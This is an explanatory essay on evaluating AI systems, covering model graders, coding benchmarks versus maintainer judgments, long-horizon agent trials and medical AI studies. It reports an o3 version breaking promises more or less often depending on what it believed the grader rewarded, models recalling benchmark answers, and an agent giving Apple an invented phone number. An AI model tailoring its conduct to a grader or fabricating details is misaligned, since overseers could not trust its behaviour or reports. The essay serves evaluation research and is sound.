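| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
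|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before it saw any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did in the 87% condition. It became far more honest when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership did not. A developer who tested this copy could mistake its behavior for a commitment to keeping promises.

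The method passed most of its checks. Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but it did less well with the model trained to please users. It also detected a change in an open OpenAI model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The difference in coding style between that model's two copies grew from 33 to 86 points in the grader's favor.

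These results come from coding tasks and unreleased versions of one model, so they don't show how common the behavior is in products. They also aren't specific to model graders, because the study counts any automated scoring process as a grader. A model could learn to aim for a passing score on a programming test in the same way.

### When checking is easier than answering

Training on a model's own verdicts can work when the model is better at checking answers than at producing them. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 may take dozens of attempts, but checking 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. A model that often fails to find the numbers could still grade its attempts correctly and learn from the ones that succeed.

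Majority voting uses a gap of this kind. In the worked example, the vote is right on 70% of questions and a single attempt on 54%, so training on the vote's answers can improve the model's single attempts. As the attempts become more alike, the gap shrinks to zero and the model stops improving.

An outside check can keep the improvement going. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes with each round of training, and adds a software tool that checks answers and can overrule the vote. Suppose the worked example had a perfect check, so that only right answers earned rewards. On the 30 questions where the vote was wrong, each round would double the odds of the right answer, raising its share from 40% to 57%, 73% and then 84%. After three rounds, overall accuracy would be 90%, compared with 67% when the model trains on its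 own votes.

For mathematical proofs, this role can be played by a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. An invalid argument earns no reward, however convincing it sounds. Tests do something similar for code, but only for the behavior they cover. Neither helps with a question the model never gets right, because no attempt earns a reward.

Even a small number of correct answers can prevent much of the damage. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, and used the answers to measure accuracy during training. Accuracy on these problems peaked at nearly the same step as on the other test sets, so the developers could have stopped training there and kept most of the gains. The model's own reward was still rising at that point and gave no reason to stop.

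## Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Programmers can check code by running it, without relying on anyone's opinion. A unit test runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. If a shop's refund function should return $40 for a kettle, the test fails whenever the function returns anything else, even if the code looks well written. Tests therefore avoid the biases of model graders, and developers also use test results as rewards when training models. But a test covers only what its writer thought to check, and the maintainers of a software project care about more than that.

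### How SWE-bench Verified works

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, which OpenAI released in August 2024. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers vetted the tasks, with three checking each one for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. Each task starts from an issue, which is a report of a bug or missing feature posted on GitHub, where the projects keep their code. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and it writes a patch, or set of changes. The benchmark then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some fail on the old code and pass only if the patch fixes the issue. Others pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to catch patches that break something else. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test.

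### What four maintainers would merge

A patch becomes part of a project's software when a maintainer, one of the programmers responsible for the project, merges it. In a March 2026 study, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers whether they would merge patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Two of them work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches on GitHub, covering 95 tasks and five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a patch, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style.

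Most of these patches had passed the tests, and METR counted the failed ones as rejected. To check that assumption, the maintainers also looked at 31 failed patches for 27 issues. They found only one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests.

Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with their own past decisions. METR therefore mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR treats 68% as the best score a patch writer could expect, and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

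Before the adjustment, the share of patches that maintainers would merge was on average 34.9 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. After it, the gap was 24.2 points. Together, the two gaps imply these averages for the five models:

| Measure | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Patch passes the tests | about 58% |
| Maintainer would merge the patch | about 23% |
| Same, adjusted for the 68% baseline | about 33% |

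METR says maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after the adjustment. Based on these averages, the share is a little over 40%.

METR's margins of error for the adjusted gap are too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in the 68%, which rests on only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. Maintainers may also have recognized human patches that were already in their project, which would make the gap look too large. But the gap could instead look too small, because dividing by 0.68 corrects for good patches that maintainers reject but not for bad ones they accept. If they accepted 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones, a model with 34% of its patches accepted would have written good ones only 41% of the time, not 50%.

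The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest after adjustment. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer reviewing patches, so the differences may reflect the person as much as the project. METR found no sign that maintainers became harsher or more lenient as they reviewed different patches for the same issue.

### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

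The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not correctly fix the issue, and some fixed it but broke other code. Better tests could have caught these errors. Other patches had poor code quality, for example because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. SWE-bench Verified's tests were never meant to measure code quality, which matters to maintainers because they have to maintain the code for years.

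The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its patches that passed without fixing the issue. Maintainers accepted barely more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet, though many more of Opus 4's rejected patches failed on quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

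A moderate gap in scores can correspond to a large gap in "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon on these tasks of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but only about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. METR warns that these estimates extrapolate from a narrow range of task lengths, but considers the large difference between them robust. It is much less sure whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference was not significant at the 5% level and shrank when METR left out models that had not been the best of their time.

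Each agent in the study had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises, so the results do not show that AI agents are unable to write code that maintainers want. One round of feedback, or instructions that spelled out the project's conventions, might have made many of the patches rejected for quality acceptable. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was released in September 2025, and METR notes that later models might get different results.

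A maintainer's decision is an informed judgment rather than an outcome, like the support manager's decision to close the kettle case. These decisions were also hypothetical. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on, and METR told them not to mind if a patch came without new tests, which favored the agents. Nobody followed the patches to see whether the accepted ones caused bugs or the rejected ones would have worked for years. The study compares test results with better-informed opinions, and the maintainers disagreed with their projects' earlier decisions on about a third of the human patches.

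### Tests that reject correct code

The tests in SWE-bench Verified also reject some correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accepted only one particular way of writing the fix. In a task from the code-checking tool pylint, the issue is a request for diagrams to include information about data types. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for behavior missing from the description.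 For example, the original human patch for `nthroot_mod`, a function in a mathematics library, fixed three separate issues and came with tests for all three, but the benchmark's description includes only one.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. Even if the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit are all sound, a perfect programmer who knew only the descriptions would struggle to score much above 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

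This is compatible with METR's finding of only one wrongly rejected fix among 27 issues, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests should be most common. METR's failed patches came partly from weaker models and were probably wrong more often. METR did not choose them at random either, so one in 27 is a rough guide. If the tests wrongly rejected a larger share of patches, the gap between tests and maintainers would be smaller than METR reports.

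Unfair tests also reward a model for having seen the answer. The projects' code is public, and AI developers often train models on it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced the parameter. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their original fixes, sometimes word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

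That recommendation lasted less than five months. Scores on the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which were then reviewed twice. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. The reviews differed most on tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of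 past changes.

A newer benchmark tries to grade patches by maintainers' standards. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes 150 tasks for which more than 20 maintainers helped define what they would accept. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a patch earns points on a weighted rubric but scores zero if it fails any criterion that would block a merge. Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, reports that FrontierCode passes bad patches 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro. The approach still depends on maintainers foreseeing what could go wrong, and people easily leave something out, as happened with the food-ordering agent's rubric.

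### How long the work takes

A programmer's employer may care more about how long the work takes to finish than about whether a patch passes tests. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to measure how AI affects that time. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had shortened the tasks by about 20%.

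Models of that time could solve 40–52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so the result surprised METR and other experts. The later study with maintainers makes it slightly less surprising, because when a patch passes the tests but is not fit to merge, a developer still has to read it, find the problems and fix them.

The 19% figure is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February 2026:

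| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Negative numbers mean AI saved time. Both newer intervals include zero, so neither group's result alone rules out that AI made no difference. METR still thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of what the participants said. It calls the trial "very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

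The trial's main weakness is that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

Holding back such tasks can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 75, a saving of 25%. If the developer holds back four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial includes only the other six, and AI cuts their total from 60 hours to 55, a saving of 8%.

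METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the time saved. Other problems make the estimates harder to interpret. Some developers did not finish all the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, so they could not say how long a single task took.

People's own estimates are much higher. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, whereas an 18% cut in time means working only 1.2 times as fast. The survey covered different people and kinds of work, so the comparison is loose. But the 2025 trial gives a reason to distrust the larger number, because the same people gave estimates and did timed work. METR's own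 staff, who knew about that trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

Speed is also a proxy for the value of the work. A researcher might use AI to spend an hour building an interactive chart that would otherwise have taken a week, but would never have spent a week on it. When METR asked respondents about the value of their work instead of its speed, the median answers fell to between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

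### Long tasks that agents try once or twice

SWE-bench tasks are small. The original human patches in METR's sample changed 17 lines of code on average. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for open-world evaluations, in which agents attempt long, messy real-world tasks and people study a few runs in detail. They point out that a task precise enough for automatic grading is also precise enough for developers to train models on, so benchmark scores can overstate ability. Benchmarks can also understate it, for example when an agent fails because a CAPTCHA blocks it. In an open-world evaluation, a person can remove such an obstacle and record the intervention.

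In the first test of the CRUX project, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times, but only once because of the agent's own error, when it lost track of login details it already had. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied.

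The app's publication is a real-world outcome, but it still depended on the judgment of Apple's reviewers, who missed several faults. The app's sound switch does nothing, and its App Store screenshot has obvious formatting errors. Kapoor and colleagues also found from the logs that the agent had given Apple an invented phone number instead of asking for a real one. A test that recorded only whether Apple published the app would have counted the attempt as a complete success.

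In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. Beforehand, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they could not resolve.

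But the resulting papers were poor. Researchers who wrote the original papers scored them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both rejections. The agents had dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments, and one stopped exploring after 5 of its planned 42 hours. They also ignored the papers' length limits and spent less than half of their budget for using the model.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which were more lenient than the experts. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but its usual verdict was only a "weak reject". An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that opinion too much weight. The AI reviewers noticed many of the faults the experts found, but gave them no more weight than minor complaints. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the agents' own reviewer recognized bad work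 or would have rejected anything, because it had no good paper to review.

The experts' verdicts have weaknesses too, because the experts knew that an AI had written the papers and had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by members of the team, acknowledges that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could have influenced the design. The team published the reviews and logs so that others could check the team's interpretation. It could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same failings, although that agent overspent early instead of leaving money unused.

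With so few runs, nobody can estimate how often an agent would succeed. An agent that gets an app published only one time in ten could still do so on its first try. An agent that writes an acceptable paper half the time has a 25% chance of failing twice in a row. At the usual 95% confidence level, two failures in two attempts rule out only success rates above 78%. Running two agents once each also can't show which is better.

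Kapoor and colleagues accept this because they want early warning of what agents can do at their best, and one success shows that something is possible. A company deciding whether to let an agent submit apps unsupervised would need to know how often it succeeds. A hundred attempts would cost about $100,000 at the price of the first run. Checking for Apple's reply less often would save most of that money, but Apple's reviewers would still have a hundred more apps to examine.

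## Medical AI judged by reviewers and by patients' outcomes

The maintainers who reviewed AI-written patches gave informed opinions, but nobody followed the patches afterwards. Medical researchers have followed patients to study AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' work at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Physicians who read the records judged that clinicians made fewer errors when they had the tool. A randomized trial then found no clear difference in how often treatment failed.

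Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. As the officer fills in the patient's record, AI Consult sends it to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a color. Green means no concerns, yellow means there is advice the officer can choose to read, and red opens a warning the officer must acknowledge but doesn't have to follow. A red warning might appear when the officer prescribes an antibiotic the patient doesn't need.

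### How HealthBench grades an answer

The cheapest way to check a medical model is to grade its answers to written questions. In OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, physicians wrote the grading criteria and a model, GPT-4.1, applies them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used the same procedure to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, explains that the grader receives one criterion at a time and decides whether the answer meets it. Some criteria describe content an answer should include, and others content it should avoid. The score is the points earned as a share of the points available.

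Suppose a parent writes that her two-month-old has a fever. An answer might earn 10 points for telling her to get medical care today and 5 for asking how she took the temperature, and lose 8 for recommending an unsuitable drug. An answer that tells her to get care today but also recommends the drug, and doesn't ask how she took the temperature, earns 2 of 15 points, or 13%.

OpenAI compared the grader with physicians on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed these data in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The data contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each of which is one criterion applied to one answer. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

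OpenAI measures a grader's agreement with physicians by macro F1. The F1 score for "met" is high when the grader finds most of the cases that a physician marked as met and adds few others. Macro F1 averages this with the same score for "not met". Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44.

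GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against physicians, and *Does the Citation Matter?* got 0.707 when it repeated the test on a sample of the data. *MeditronFO* (2026) calculates that physicians score 0.672 against one another, and that a newer grader, Google's Gemma-4-31B, scores 0.698 against them. On a subset of only 52 cases, *JHealthBench-L* (2026) found that graders scored lower than physicians, at about 0.67 compared with 0.73. Over the full data, the graders match physicians about as well as physicians match one another. But Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a particular conversation, so a model's HealthBench score depends partly on its grader, even without the self-preference that some graders show on this benchmark.

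### What the grader misses

The comparison with physicians sets a low bar when physicians often disagree. In *Position*, a paper arguing that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) examined 5,105 cases in which two physicians and GPT-4.1 had each judged whether an answer was factually accurate.

| Verdict of the two physicians | Cases | GPT-4.1 called the answer accurate |
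|---|---|---|
| Both said accurate | 3,396 | 93% |
| Split | 1,258 | 83% |
| Both said inaccurate | 451 | 55% |

GPT-4.1 passed more than half of the answers in which two physicians independently found an error. Yet it agreed with individual physicians on 79% of verdicts, while the physicians agreed with each other on 75%. Its agreement was high because it called 88% of the answers accurate, and the physicians also called most of them (79%) accurate. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is about 0.24 between GPT-4.1 and a physician and 0.26 between two physicians.

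Kaul and Khurshid also object that nobody knows which verdicts are right. The same counts could result if GPT-4.1 were right on every case and the physicians on 78.5% of them, or if GPT-4.1 were right on 66% and the physicians on 88%. These are extreme possibilities, and it would be odd if physicians who agreed with each other were usually wrong. But the data contain only opinions, which cannot rule out either possibility.

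Choosing physicians more carefully would not remove much of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in individual physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while 82% depended on neither the physician nor the criterion. The odds of physicians disagreeing were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement a little, although missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

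### What physicians found in Penda's records

Penda tested AI Consult more rigorously between January and April 2025 by giving it to about half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares their visits with those of clinicians who did not have the tool. Penda and OpenAI ran the study together, and OpenAI paid for it. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, although the two groups add up to 39,579.

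A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of these visits from 1 to 5 for history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment, where 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. They did not know that the study was about an AI tool. Korom and colleagues then had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the records with the same instructions. The table shows how much less common errors were among clinicians with the tool:

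| Type of error | Physicians' ratings | GPT-4.1's ratings | o3's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Tests | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that physicians found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and a treatment error in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

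Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa was 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment), so a rating of any single visit is unreliable. But the raters didn't know which clinicians had the tool, so their disagreements were more likely to hide a real difference between clinicians with and without it than to create a false one.

The models' larger estimates deserve more suspicion. Korom and colleagues suggest that they may reflect Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. Clinicians with the tool had spent weeks revising their notes until GPT-4o flagged no more problems, and two other models from the same company then graded those notes. Both models agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with each other, which would normally be a reason to trust them. But agreement on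 individual visits does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the tool's effect, because grading one group slightly too leniently can change the estimate while barely changing the agreement.

Penda also called patients eight days after their visit. Among those it reached, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

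### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study of what happened to patients. The trial ran at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025, with funding from the Gates Foundation. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients and analyzed 9,347, after losing contact with some and excluding others whose visits had not followed the trial's rules.

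Research assistants called patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing whose clinicians had the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two physicians reviewed each reported event, also without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool. The measure still involves judgment, but of what happened to the patient after the visit.

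A separate review of 2,000 visits confirmed that the tool improved the records:

| Measure | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis recorded | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Comprehensive notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Appropriate treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio above 1 means the odds were higher with the tool, which is good for the three ratings of records and bad for treatment failure. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

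### Why the adjusted result points the other way

The raw failure rates give an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly against the tool, while the adjusted ratio of 0.77 favors it. The adjustment accounts for which clinic and clinical officer each patient visited, and patients in the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic treated 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic treated 2% and 13%. Such an imbalance can happen because the researchers randomized clinical officers instead of patients, and each clinic had few officers.

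An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result. Clinic A sees sicker patients, and most of its officers happen to have the tool.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 36 of 1,200 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 12 of 1,200 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 39 of 1,600 (2.4%) | 28 of 1,600 (1.8%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic (odds ratio about 0.75). Yet the combined failure rate is higher with the tool, because three quarters of its patients attended the clinic where failure was more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

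Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal in their results, but the uneven spread is the likely cause. Differences between officers may also contribute, since one officer with many patients and many failures affects the raw rate more than the adjusted ratio. The model's estimates favored the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, though each estimate is very uncertain. The adjusted ratio is the better guide to the tool's effect because it mostly compares patients within the same clinic.

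### What an interval of 0.55 to 1.08 allows

The confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. Because that range includes no change, the trial did not show that the tool prevents failures, but it also did not rule out a reduction that any health service would want. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to 1 more.

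The trial was too small to show whether the tool lowers the failure rate. Its planners chose a sample large enough to detect a halving of that rate, from 2% to 1%. If the tool's real effect is the 23% reduction in the main estimate, a trial with this precision would produce a statistically significant result only about a third of the time. Raising that to 80%, the usual target, would take about 32,000 patients, 3.4 times as many as in this trial. The researchers cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a difference in hospital stays and deaths, which occurred in 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it.

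The tool now looks unlikely to halve treatment failures, but a smaller benefit remains plausible and could be worth having at a cost of 4 cents per patient. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers also found that spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool. That would more than cover the cost of running the model, though not necessarily of building and maintaining the whole system.

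### Why better records may not mean healthier patients

Physicians in the 2025 study found treatment errors in about half of all visits, while treatment failed for about 2% of patients in the trial. The two studies used different definitions, but the contrast suggests that most of what reviewers call errors do not lead to a failure detectable within two weeks. The most common diagnoses in the trial were infections and fevers, many of which clear up whatever the clinician does. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency care on arrival, for whom a missed warning sign could matter most. With a failure rate this low, even a perfect tool could prevent treatment failure in only about 2% of patients.

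For the advice to help patients, clinicians also have to act on it. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinical officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases, partly followed it in 57% and ignored it in 23%. The panel judged the officer's decision unjustified in 72% of cases.

Penda had seen this problem in the earlier study. During the first month, treatment errors were only 4% less common among clinicians with the tool. Managers then began coaching clinicians and showing them how their response to red alerts compared with their colleagues'. In the following weeks, errors were 13% less common. The trial added no such incentives, so it tested the tool as clinicians would ordinarily use it.

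Another difficulty is that reviewers see only the record. AI Consult prompts clinicians to add missing details, and toward the end of the 2025 study, the median note was 600 characters long for clinicians with the tool and 490 for those without it. Suppose two clinicians each tell a mother to bring her child back if the fever lasts three days, but only one writes it down. A reviewer would mark down the clinician who didn't for leaving out the follow-up plan, although both children received the same care.

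The trial found no clear difference in most of the specific decisions it checked. Among patients with a high fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Treatment rates for newly diagnosed high blood pressure did not differ significantly either. These groups were small, so the results do not rule out moderate improvements. Better records could still reflect better decisions, and the lower spending on antibiotics suggests that some decisions did change.

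The outcome can also mislead. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think this reflects whether patients felt they had got the medicine they needed. If AI Consult leads an officer not to prescribe a useless antibiotic, a dissatisfied patient may come back with the same cough, and the visit could count as a treatment failure in the trial.

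Several features of the trial may also have hidden a benefit. Officers with and without the tool worked in the same clinics and could learn from one another. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool. Penda's standards were already high, and two weeks is too short to see the effects of better care for conditions such as diabetes. The tool might therefore do more elsewhere or over a longer period, but these features of the trial are not evidence that it does.

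### Chatbots and members of the public

AI Consult advises trained clinicians, but many people take their symptoms directly to a chatbot. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well chatbots help people who use them this way, in a study of 1,298 people in the United Kingdom.

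Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best response to each. The options ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a health website.

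Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models. In a third test, GPT-4o played the patient and consulted each model.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people with a model | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People without a model chose the best response about as often as people with one, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

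The scoring exaggerates the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, which favors longer answers, and participants named only 1.3 conditions on average. The right-hand column gives a fairer comparison because everyone chose a single response. Scores in that column were at least 12 points lower when real people used the models than when the models answered alone, and the models' own score was not high.

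The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that in 16 of them, the person's first message left out necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the person added more later. In two conversations about the sudden headache, a case of bleeding around the brain, both people told GPT-4o about the pain, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the pain had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

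Even when a model mentioned the right condition, people often left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and about a third of these were right. Of the conditions people named, 39% were right, so people were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones from the models' suggestions.

### Why simulated patients did not predict real ones

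Developers want to replace human testers with simulated ones because a model can hold thousands of conversations overnight. In Bean and colleagues' study, the simulated patients were more successful than real people. A constant gap would be easy to correct, but the simulated patients' results also didn't show which scenarios people would find difficult, which is a more serious problem.

Simulated patients' scores were a poor guide to real people's scores. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on a scenario, real people scored only about 3 points higher at choosing the best response with GPT-4o and Llama 3, and 2 points higher with Command R+. At naming conditions, real people scored the same or slightly lower with all three models. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios, but all are far below the increase of about 10 points expected if the simulated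 patients were a reliable guide.

The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. Each simulated patient tried every scenario ten times with each model, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, its choice of response was right all ten times or wrong all ten times. Real people given the same scenario described it differently, left out different symptoms and drew different conclusions from similar advice.

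The instructions probably contributed to this. Researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, put the scenario into simple language and not invent symptoms. But GPT-4o had the whole scenario and nothing to make it omit that the headache was sudden. It also still had its medical knowledge, which may have helped it recognize the right suggestion. Telling it to omit details at random would make the patients more varied, but would reproduce human mistakes only if researchers already knew which details people tend to leave out.

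Exam scores were also a poor guide to how well people did when using the models. The researchers tested the models on 236 medical licensing questions from MedQA covering the same medical conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

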